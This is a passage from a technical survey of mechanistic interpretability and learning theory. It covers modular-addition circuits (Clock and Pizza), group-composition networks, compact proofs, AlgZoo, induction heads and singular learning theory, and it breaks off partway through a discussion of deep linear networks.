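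The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock face, 6 + 8, 1 + 1 and 11 + 3 all give 2, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 1 o'clock and 7 o'clock. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only needs to work out which line the midpoint is on. In symbols, the midpoint is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

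Its angle is half of what the network needs, and it may point in the opposite direction. Absolute values fix both problems, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. The resulting logit is

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The first factor is that the method cannot distinguish between the sums of opposite numbers. On a clock face, 4 + 10 gives 2 and 5 + 11 gives 4, but both pairs have their midpoint at the exact centre. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. The constant-attention network scored 32.8 per cent with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

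The same factor distinguishes the two algorithms, because the correct answer's logit depends on the distance between the inputs in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits of the constant-attention network, against 75 per cent for the Clock formula. The algorithm can therefore be identified from the logits, unlike in cases of non-identifiability where several circuits fit equally well. The circular embeddings alone would have suggested that both networks were Clocks.

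Zhong and colleagues then gradually varied the strength of attention and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock, which came later in wider networks. But only 34 per cent of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 per cent of their networks with two to four layers. Clock and Pizza, the two algorithms researchers understand best, are therefore a minority of what training produces, even for addition.

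### Groups, and multiplication in disguise

The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members, where the result is also in the set. One member changes nothing (here 0), every member has an inverse that undoes it, and when combining three in a row it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair is combined first. The non-zero numbers modulo a prime also form a group under multiplication.

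Earlier studies had concluded that networks multiply by a less interpretable method than they add, because the Fourier transform of their weights showed every frequency. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), those studies had used the wrong transform. Modulo 7, every non-zero number is a power of 3, so 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding the exponents to get $3^5$, which equals 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Once the numbers are arranged by exponent, the network's weights show a few clean frequencies, and the algorithm is the familiar one for addition.

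Composing shuffles is harder than modular addition because the order matters. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards form a group called $S_5$. Doing one shuffle and then another has the same effect as a single shuffle, which the network has to predict.

### Matrices or cosets

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that a network with one hidden layer turns each shuffle into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Mathematicians call this assignment a representation if the product of two shuffles' matrices is always the matrix for the combined shuffle. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the Clock is a special case.

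To score a candidate answer, the network would perform both input shuffles, undo the candidate shuffle, and take the trace of the resulting matrix (the sum of its diagonal). If each shuffle is written as a five-by-five matrix of zeros and ones, the trace counts the cards that end up where they began, which is all five for the right answer and three for an answer that is wrong by one swap.

Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's 120 logits. Ablating the activations that corresponded to the product of the larger matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. They also trained networks on seven groups and found the same general method each time, although the representations the networks used varied with the random seed. They did not work out how the ReLU neurons multiply matrices.

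In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture and found no matrix multiplication, except for a trivial case that tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even. They found that each neuron sorts shuffles into classes called cosets. For example, all 24 shuffles that send card A to place 2 form one coset.

For example, a neuron can check whether card A ends up in place 5 by assigning the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It adds the value of the place where the first shuffle puts card A, then subtracts the value of the place from which the second shuffle fills place 5. If the first shuffle puts card A in place 2 and the second moves the card in place 2 to place 5, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0 and the neuron stays silent. If the second shuffle instead fills place 5 from place 4, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4 and the neuron fires, which proves that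 card A is somewhere else. The neuron also stays silent when the sum is negative, so a partner with the signs reversed covers those cases. Twenty-five such checks, one for each card and place, identify the final arrangement.

Both groups supported their accounts with ablations, but Stander and colleagues pointed out that the earlier ablations were equally consistent with the coset account. They therefore designed interventions to test their own account. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0 per cent, while flipping both left it at 100 per cent. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which makes the partner neurons unnecessary, reduced the loss. They considered this last result especially strong evidence because the matrix account gave no reason to expect it.

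Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on a network that they knew could not be using the coset method, and the results went in the same direction. The tests could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weak evidence for it, because networks that use other mechanisms can pass them too.

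### The shape that both groups had missed

Wu and colleagues found that both descriptions of the neurons were correct but that neither explained how the neurons work together. Both descriptions left out a set of points that the matrices rearrange. For example, rotating or reflecting a tetrahedron rearranges its four corners. Each such movement is a matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had seen, and also a rearrangement of the corners. The movements that take a given corner to the same place form a coset, as Stander and colleagues had seen.

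Each neuron handles one ordered pair of corners, $b$ and $b'$. For a candidate answer $z$ to the inputs $x$ and $y$, the circuit computes

$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} b^\top \rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\, b' \ \text{ReLU}\big[a^\top(b - b')\big],$$

where $\rho$ gives the matrix of a shuffle and $a$ is a fixed vector. The shuffle in brackets is what remains of the candidate after undoing both inputs, so it changes nothing when the candidate is right.

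A triangle shows why the right answer scores highest. Its corners are vectors of length 1, so the dot product of a corner with itself is 1 and with another corner −0.5. If $a$ gives the three corners the values 1, 0 and −1, only three pairs have a positive difference: first and second (1), first and third (2), and second and third (1). For the right answer, every pair has a product of −0.5, and the score is 0.5 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 2. For a wrong answer that differs by a swap of the first two corners, the first pair's product becomes 1 and the score falls to −1 + 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The other four wrong answers score 0.5 or −1.

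This account also shows why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of $S_5$ much more often than another of the same dimension, which Chughtai and colleagues could not explain. The more common one needs a shape with 5 corners, so 25 neurons cover all pairs of corners, while the other needs at least 10 corners and so at least 100 neurons.

Each of the three studies had only three or four authors. Stander's and Wu's groups deliberately copied the first paper's set-up, so different networks could not explain the disagreement.

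### Proofs as a measure of explanation

A more elegant account can still be wrong, and Wu and colleagues relied on a stricter test than interventions. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced it in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Anyone can prove a small network's accuracy by running it on every input, which takes a long calculation but no understanding of how the network works. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof. Where the explanation leaves something open, the proof has to assume the worst case, so a vague or inaccurate explanation gives only a weak guarantee of accuracy.

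Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 tiny transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it and copies what it attends to.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check each path through the network separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
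| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates of some sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs to consider only sequences with at most three different numbers, because the network's structure guarantees the rest. The third also uses the fact that the attention weight depends almost entirely on a number's size. Among proofs of similar length, the proved accuracy tended to be higher for networks that fitted this description more closely.

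Noise is the weak point of these proofs. If a proof approximates several matrices in a row, it must assume that the small errors combine in the worst possible way, although in practice they mostly don't. The bound can then be too weak to guarantee anything, even when the explanation is nearly right. Gross and colleagues doubt that there is always a short reason why the errors stay small, so such proofs may be hard to use on large models.

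For the shuffling networks, Wu and colleagues built an idealised network that follows the proposed explanation exactly. For example, if its right answer leads by 10 logits and the real network can deviate from it by at most 6, the real network must also be right. They ran this proof on 100 networks trained on $S_5$, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of them. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for checking every input. A proof based on cosets alone gave a lower bound of 0 per cent accuracy for every network, and the matrix account left too much unspecified to give a useful guarantee.

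The new proof also failed for about half of the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks departed from the explanation, for example by leaving out some pairs of corners. Interventions had not revealed this. But a failed proof doesn't refute an explanation, since a better proof might succeed, and turning an informal account into a proof involves choices. The dispute is settled for roughly half of the networks, and nobody yet has a complete account of the others.

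### AlgZoo

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had funded Gross and colleagues' work, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of even smaller networks. They have 8 to 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC thinks researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

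Under its standard, which differs a little from proof, an explanation has to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from the weights, without trying examples. The estimate should be at least as close as one from random sampling with the same amount of computing. For a network that is right 95.3 per cent of the time, 10,000 random examples give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, so sampling is hard to beat.

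The smallest network ARC describes has 10 parameters and compares two numbers. Near the boundary between the two answers, its decision depends on $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ differ by about one part in 2,048. It therefore gives the wrong answer only when the inputs are almost equal, and the geometry implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC also more or less understands a network with 32 parameters that handles three numbers.

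The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Some of its neurons have clear roles. One keeps the largest number seen up to the step before last, and others keep the largest number with one position left out. This helps because the second-largest number is the largest one left when the overall largest is ignored. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that scores 99 per cent. But the analysis covers only 5 of the trained network's 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 are more densely connected. ARC also hasn't matched most of the trained neurons to the 22 in the handmade network. It would regard an estimate that matched sampling as a major breakthrough, and set this as a public challenge. Readers soon described several more neurons, but mostly by observing their behaviour, which does not meet the standard.

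### Why training finds Fourier features

Reverse engineering shows what a finished network does. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that even a perfect account of this kind does not explain why training finds the Fourier features that can represent modular addition.

Morwani and colleagues gave a partial answer in *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization* (2023). The margin is the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one. They studied networks with one hidden layer, neurons that square their input, and weights of a fixed total size, and proved that in the networks with the largest margin, each neuron uses a single frequency. For other groups, the largest-margin networks use the representations that Chughtai and colleagues had observed. Weight decay pushes training towards such networks because they can reach the same margin with smaller weights.

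According to the theorem, every frequency should appear, which would be 56 frequencies for a modulus of 113. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that MLPs with one hidden layer learn roughly that many, while transformers learn far fewer. The theorem also describes only the best possible endpoint, which training might never reach.

Kunin and colleagues described how networks learn features during training in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025). If all the weights start very small, the neurons are almost inactive at first, and their weights slowly align with whichever feature would reduce the error most. The weights of one group of neurons then grow quickly, the error drops, and the other neurons align with whichever feature would most reduce the remaining error. For modular addition with neurons that square their input, this predicts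 that the network learns frequencies one after another, starting with the strongest one in the vectors that encode the inputs.

The usual encoding, a list of zeros with a single 1, contains all frequencies equally, so it doesn't determine which ones a network learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the selection as a lottery. Each neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency, and the frequencies compete until one dominates. The winner is one that started out large, with its input and output waves already nearly aligned. This would explain why the learned frequencies differ from one random seed to the next.

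Marchetti and colleagues extended the theory to other groups and longer sequences in *Sequential Group Composition* (2026). They proved that two-layer networks learn one representation at a time, again in an order that depends on the encoding. These networks need exponentially more neurons as the sequence gets longer, whereas deeper networks can combine the elements in stages.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* criticises an earlier analysis for writing the weights as Fourier waves from the start, and so assuming part of what it set out to explain. It tries to derive the waves from the training data by finding which terms dominate the first updates to the weights. Like most of these theories, it studies two-layer networks. Nobody has yet derived in the same way which of the non-circular solutions a deeper transformer will learn.

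## Induction heads and theories of how they form

Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, are a more realistic test for theories of learning than modular addition. They appear in transformer language models of many sizes, and GPT-2's name circuit includes four of them. They tend to form within a short period of training, and several theorists have tried to explain why.

### Two heads that continue a pattern

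*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) first described induction heads, in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Suppose each word is one token, "Privet Drive" occurs early in a text, and the latest word is "Privet" again. The pattern is A B ... A, and the model should predict B, which is "Drive".

In the first layer, a previous token head at "Drive" attends one position back and copies information about "Privet" into the residual stream at "Drive". In the second layer, the induction head at the latest "Privet" computes a query that matches "Privet". Its keys come from what the first head wrote, so the best match is at "Drive", not at the earlier "Privet". The induction head attends there and copies "Drive", raising its logit as the next word. If the latest word has not occurred before, the head attends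 to a special token at the start of the text and does almost nothing.

One standard attention layer cannot form an induction head, because the key at each token would carry no information about the token before it. One-layer models can copy words, but they rely on training statistics about which words are likely to follow which. An induction head doesn't need these statistics, so Elhage and colleagues tested the heads on random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right positions. Their weights also fitted the explanation, since they mostly matched tokens with themselves and copied what the head attended to.

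### A sudden change early in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier text to improve later predictions without changing its weights. They studied 34 transformers during training and measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th.

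In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

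The change in the models' predictions was also consistent with induction heads forming. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at completing "The Dursleys" when it recurred. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

Olsson and colleagues tried to establish causation in two ways. They first altered the architecture so that each head could mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

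$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $\alpha$ separately for each head and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. This does the previous token head's job, so a single layer can now continue patterns. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. The researchers also ablated individual heads in the small models. In those without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

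They did not run ablations on their full-scale models, and they had as few as 15 training snapshots for large models. They assessed the evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

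They also named a plausible alternative for the large models. The window might be when a model first learns to combine its layers, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms that use context possible. Even if the score stays constant after the window, different heads may become responsible for it.

### A smaller role in larger models

Many people use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo". An induction head can't copy that answer, because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt.

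Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task. To find function-vector heads, they scrambled the answers in a prompt's examples and replaced one head's output with that head's average output over intact prompts for the same task. A head scored highly if this raised the probability of the right answer. In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top heads of the two types overlapped little or not at all.

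However, many heads showed both behaviours to some degree, which had confused earlier ablations. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models with over a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads reduced accuracy on few-example tasks about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads reduced accuracy severely. On Olsson's measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models, so the disagreement was largely about what to measure.

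In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but no function-vector heads turned into induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that learning to copy helps a model learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

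Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model with a billion parameters but excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7 per cent of the tokens. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower than that of a normally trained model, and the sudden change disappeared. Excluding the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying.

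Yet the model still learned tasks whose answers it could not copy, and at about the same time as the normal model. On 34 such tasks its accuracy was 19.5 per cent, against 20.6 for the normal model. In some prompts, another example happened to have the right answer. Without such examples, the altered model scored 22.1 per cent and the normal model 15.1. This is good evidence that the abrupt transition is not a necessary step. It doesn't show that a model could learn these tasks without any induction heads, because the altered model still developed some weak ones. The evidence is also limited because the main results come from one training run of each model.

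Induction heads remain important for continuing patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated all the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the models' predictions of synthetic sequences fell to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed slightly above chance. MLP layers also contribute to copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated the strongest induction head in small open models and found that ablating the MLP layer at the same depth impaired copying at least as much.

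A model's architecture also affects how much it relies on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studied models that gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly. These models relied more on induction heads than an ordinary model did, although function-vector heads still mattered more for learning from a few examples.

### Why the output weights learn first

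Theorists have had to simplify both the text and the network to derive how the circuit forms. In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues generated sequences of characters using letter-pair statistics from Shakespeare. Each sequence had a few trigger characters, and each trigger was always followed by a partner character chosen afresh for that sequence. If "a" was a trigger and "b" its partner, "b" followed every "a" in that sequence. When the triggers were the same in every sequence, a two-layer transformer with one head in each layer predicted the partners with over 99 per cent accuracy, while a one-layer transformer managed about 55 per cent.

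They then simplified the two-layer network by fixing its embeddings at random values and freezing several other matrices. A matrix that still learns can act as an associative memory,

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top,$$

in which $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the link from input $u_i$ to output $v_j$. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so multiplying $W$ by $u_i$ returns the outputs linked to that input, with little interference from the others.

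In this network, the induction head's output matrix has to learn before the matrices that control attention. At the start, attention is spread almost evenly over the text. When a trigger occurs for the second time, its partner is certain to be in the context, while other characters are no more common than usual. The output matrix can therefore learn to promote the characters it receives, even though the head doesn't yet attend to the right one. Directing the second head's attention helps only once the output matrix has learned this, and directing the first head's attention helps only after that.

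Bietti and colleagues proved that three gradient steps, one for each matrix in this order, are enough to build the circuit. The theorem applies to a simplified set-up with unlimited data and imposes the order, so it doesn't show that ordinary training must follow the same route. Their experiments give some support for this order, since the attention matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had learned its associations.

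### A plateau and then a jump

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, studied why the change is sudden. His network saw eight labelled items and had to label a ninth, which belonged to the same class as at least one of the others. It could memorise which label went with each class, or find the matching item in the context and copy its label. More classes made memorising harder, and more examples of the ninth item's class in the context favoured copying.

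The network first learned to pick one of the eight labels in its context at random, which raised accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Accuracy then plateaued before jumping to 100% as the induction head formed. Reddy reproduced the jump with a model that had a trainable classifier and only three other parameters, which control attention to the previous token, the match between the target and an earlier item, and attention to labels in general. The jump still occurred when he fixed the third parameter at zero, so learning to attend to labels did not cause it.

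Reddy's explanation is that the steps of the circuit depend on one another. As a rough illustration, suppose the benefit is $pq$, where $p$ is the strength of the previous token head and $q$ is the strength of the match. If both are 0.01, increasing $p$ by 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the benefit. Once $q$ has reached 0.5, the same increase adds 0.005, 50 times as much. Progress is slow until both parts exist, and then each speeds up the other. Reddy's own analysis uses three nested functions that the network learns in sequence. It is a model fitted to the phenomenon rather than a proof about the full network.

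*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found a similar plateau on a task with two possible answers, where accuracy stayed near 50 per cent and then rose to 99.99 per cent. According to Sawant and Krejčí, researchers separated the contributions of the circuit's steps by clamping, which holds part of the computation fixed during training. They also found that several induction heads formed in parallel, and when the strongest was ablated, weaker ones took over with almost no loss of accuracy.

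### A guarantee for gradient descent

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) proved a stronger result in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*. In their task, each symbol depends on at most one earlier position, its parent. The parents' positions are the same in every sequence, but the probabilities of each symbol given its parent's symbol change between sequences. The network therefore has to learn the parents' positions during training and estimate the probabilities from the context.

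When the parent is always the previous position, the solution is an induction head. It finds every earlier occurrence of the latest symbol and averages over the symbols that followed, whereas Bietti's task always has a single correct partner.

Suppose a sequence is made up of two symbols, and each symbol repeats the one before it, called its parent, 90 per cent of the time. Symbols two positions apart then agree 82 per cent of the time, and symbols three positions apart about 76 per cent, so the parent is the most informative position. Nichani and colleagues proved that the gradient for the first layer is largest at the parent, because the gradient there equals a standard measure of how much one symbol reveals about another. Gradient descent therefore moves the first layer's attention towards the parent.

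They trained only two attention matrices, one after the other, starting from simple values. They assumed unlimited data, sequences that are long compared with the number of symbols, and probabilities that never get too close to zero. Under these conditions, the loss approaches its minimum as sequences get longer, and the trained network also works with probabilities unlike those in training. They did not prove this for symbols with several parents, where different heads have to specialise in different parents.

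In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found in experiments that three of these account for the induction head's emergence. The time until the head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

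All these theories use artificial sequences and small networks. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) said it was still unclear when and why such heads form on natural language.

### Measuring how tightly the data fix the weights

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which describes how much a network's weights can change before its performance gets noticeably worse. The theory doesn't require a guess about the circuit.

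Take all the weight settings near a trained solution whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of that solution's loss, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be their volume. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly like

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient.

With one weight $w$, the losses $w^2$ and $w^4$ both have their minimum at zero. The loss $w^2$ is below $\varepsilon$ on an interval of width $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. For $w^4$ the width is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/4.

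| Allowed loss $\varepsilon$ | Width for $w^2$ | Width for $w^4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter shrinks the first interval to a hundredth of its length and the second to a tenth. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds 0 to $\lambda$. If the data fully determine all $d$ weights of a model, $\lambda$ is $d/2$, but neural networks usually have a lower $\lambda$ because their weights can move freely in many directions. Smoothly changing the coordinates that describe the weights leaves $\lambda$ unchanged, according to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026).

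The coefficient matters because it affects which solution a Bayesian learner prefers. Such a learner keeps a probability for every weight setting and updates it as data arrive. With $n$ examples, it favours the region with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L$ is the loss of the best solution in that region. Suppose a complicated solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a simple one but a coefficient 10 higher. With 10,000 examples, the complicated solution gains 10 from its lower loss and pays 92 for its complexity, so the simple one wins. With 200,000 examples, it gains 200 and pays 122. The preference switches at about 117,000 examples, which would look like a sudden change in what the learner has learned.

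### Estimates and stages of training

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a large network, and exact values are hard to derive even for small ones. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) proves only upper bounds in cases that earlier formulas did not cover. In practice researchers use an estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced, which *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) writes as

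$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big).$$

Here $w^*$ is the trained solution and $L_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples. The average is over weight settings drawn with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2\big).$$

A larger $\beta$ favours settings with low loss, and a larger $\gamma$ keeps them close to the trained weights. The usual sampler takes repeated gradient steps with added noise. Without the $\gamma$ term, the formula gives exactly 1/2 for the loss $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$.

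Developmental interpretability applies this estimate to many snapshots of one training run. Where the estimate jumps, new internal structure may have formed, and researchers look for it with other methods. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that most of this work has used fairly small networks and that its validation is preliminary. Researchers have also estimated coefficients for individual attention heads to track how they specialise.

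In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) sets the larger goal of understanding how training data produce internal structure and how that structure determines later behaviour. His reason is that two models can behave identically in training and differently afterwards. *Patterning* (2026) uses related quantities called susceptibilities to connect data with structure. *Math for AI safety* reports that such methods have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter model. Researchers still have to investigate what each candidate computes, because the geometry doesn't show this.

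The theory also has a basic gap, because it is exact for Bayesian learning but companies train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which takes small steps based on batches of examples. Hoogland acknowledges this gap and treats the Bayesian results as predictions to check against real networks.

### A test against a known circuit

Researchers have applied these estimates to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) point out that none of that work had an independently identified mechanism to compare the estimates with. To supply one, they used interventions to find a circuit of 26 parts in Pythia-1B that helps the model choose the right closing bracket. They then examined all 144 heads and MLP layers at 154 points in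 training.

Their first criticism is that the sampler, with standard settings, moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the neighbourhood of the trained solution. With a setting strict enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected little except the assumed distribution of the weights.

When Ji and colleagues kept the samples in a region where predictions hardly changed, almost the whole estimate came from Fisher information, an older measure of how strongly small changes in the weights affect a model's predictions. In a typical case at one standard setting, the correction beyond Fisher information was 0.032 per cent of the estimate. On this evidence, singular learning theory adds little to the older measure at this scale.

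The geometry followed the circuit to some extent. During training, changes in a part's total Fisher information had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablating that part. But replacing the part's own ablation effect with the typical effect across the whole model gave almost the same correlation, 0.50. The measure was therefore a better indicator of when the model was changing than of which part was responsible.

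Another estimate, which counts the directions in which the data constrain the weights, was more specific to individual parts. But it barely correlated with the growth of the circuit's parts (0.09). Those parts grew stronger along directions that were already constrained, which does not change the count.

At the end of training, estimates of the learning coefficient ranked the 144 parts similarly to ablation, with a correlation of 0.64. For brackets in ordinary text, where nobody had identified the circuit, the correlation was 0.16.

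## Learning mechanics, a programme for a mathematical theory of training

Each theory of how induction heads or Fourier features form covers one mechanism in a simplified network. In an April 2026 paper, revised that November, Simon and colleagues argued that such results are the beginnings of a general theory of training. The 14 researchers, most of them at universities and research institutes, call this theory learning mechanics, after classical and statistical mechanics in physics.

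Proponents of learning mechanics are optimistic about a mathematical theory of training because developers know the exact rule that updates the weights and can record every step of training. Such a theory is difficult to develop because billions of weights affect one another and nobody has a simple description of the data.

### Typical behaviour instead of guarantees

Older learning theorists mainly tried to bound how much worse a model could do on new data than on its training data, using some measure of the model's complexity. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed how little such bounds could explain about neural networks. They gave the pictures in ImageNet random labels, and a standard classifier still learned 95 per cent of them. The same kind of network, trained in the same way on the true labels, does well on new pictures. A bound that depends only on the network and the training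 method is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

Simon and colleagues want to predict what usually happens in training, not what could happen in the worst case. They focus on coarse quantities, such as the average loss, instead of individual weights. Physicists similarly use a simple law to relate a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without following each molecule.

The paper sets seven requirements for the theory. It should start from the basic equations of training, make exact quantitative statements, and pass simple experimental tests. It should describe the training process, the internal representations and the final weights together. It should also be intuitive, useful to engineers and safety researchers, and explicit about where it stops working. Simon and colleagues expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, which would limit its use to interpretability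 researchers, whose most complete explanations are of small networks.

They offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging.

| Evidence | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified cases with exact solutions | Networks without nonlinear functions | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits that simplify the mathematics | Infinitely wide networks | A gas with infinitely many molecules |
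| Simple empirical laws | Loss falls predictably as models grow | Kepler's laws |
| Training settings with separable effects | Learning rates that carry over between widths | The Reynolds number, which predicts turbulence |
| Behaviour shared by different systems | Similar representations in different models | Magnets and fluids behaving alike near a critical point |

### Two empirical laws

Scaling laws are the best-known regularity in deep learning. Within one family of models, the loss on new data falls as a power law when developers add parameters, data or computing power. For a model of size $N$,

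$$L(N) = L_\infty + A N^{-\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, making a model ten times larger would remove about 21 per cent of the avoidable loss, whatever its original size.

The scaling law is still an empirical pattern without an established theoretical explanation, and nobody can yet calculate $\alpha$ in advance for realistic models. Proposed explanations involve the geometry of the data, superposition, and power laws in the tasks, and the architecture and training method may matter too. Simon and colleagues consider predicting the exponents a decisive test of any theory of scaling.

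Theorists understand a second law better. Suppose the loss along one direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}cw^2$, where $c$ is the curvature. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta c$. If $\eta$ is 0.1, a curvature of 15 gives a factor of −0.5, so $w$ shrinks, while a curvature of 25 gives −1.5, so $w$ oscillates more and more widely. The boundary between shrinking and growing is $c = 2/\eta$, which is 20 here.

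When researchers train networks on the whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature of the loss typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays there. Training doesn't diverge, because the loss isn't exactly quadratic and the weights' oscillations push them towards flatter regions. Theorists can now closely predict the path of the weights in this setting, but they still can't fully explain why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

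### Why strong patterns come first

Much of the intuition for the theory comes from deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions. A two-layer version computes $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$. A single matrix could represent the same function, but training is still nonlinear because the weights of the two layers multiply each other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations for this case.

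Suppose the network learns the properties of four living things: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength $s$. A strong pattern separates animals, which move, from plants, which don't. A weaker one separates the canary, which flies, from the salmon, which swims.

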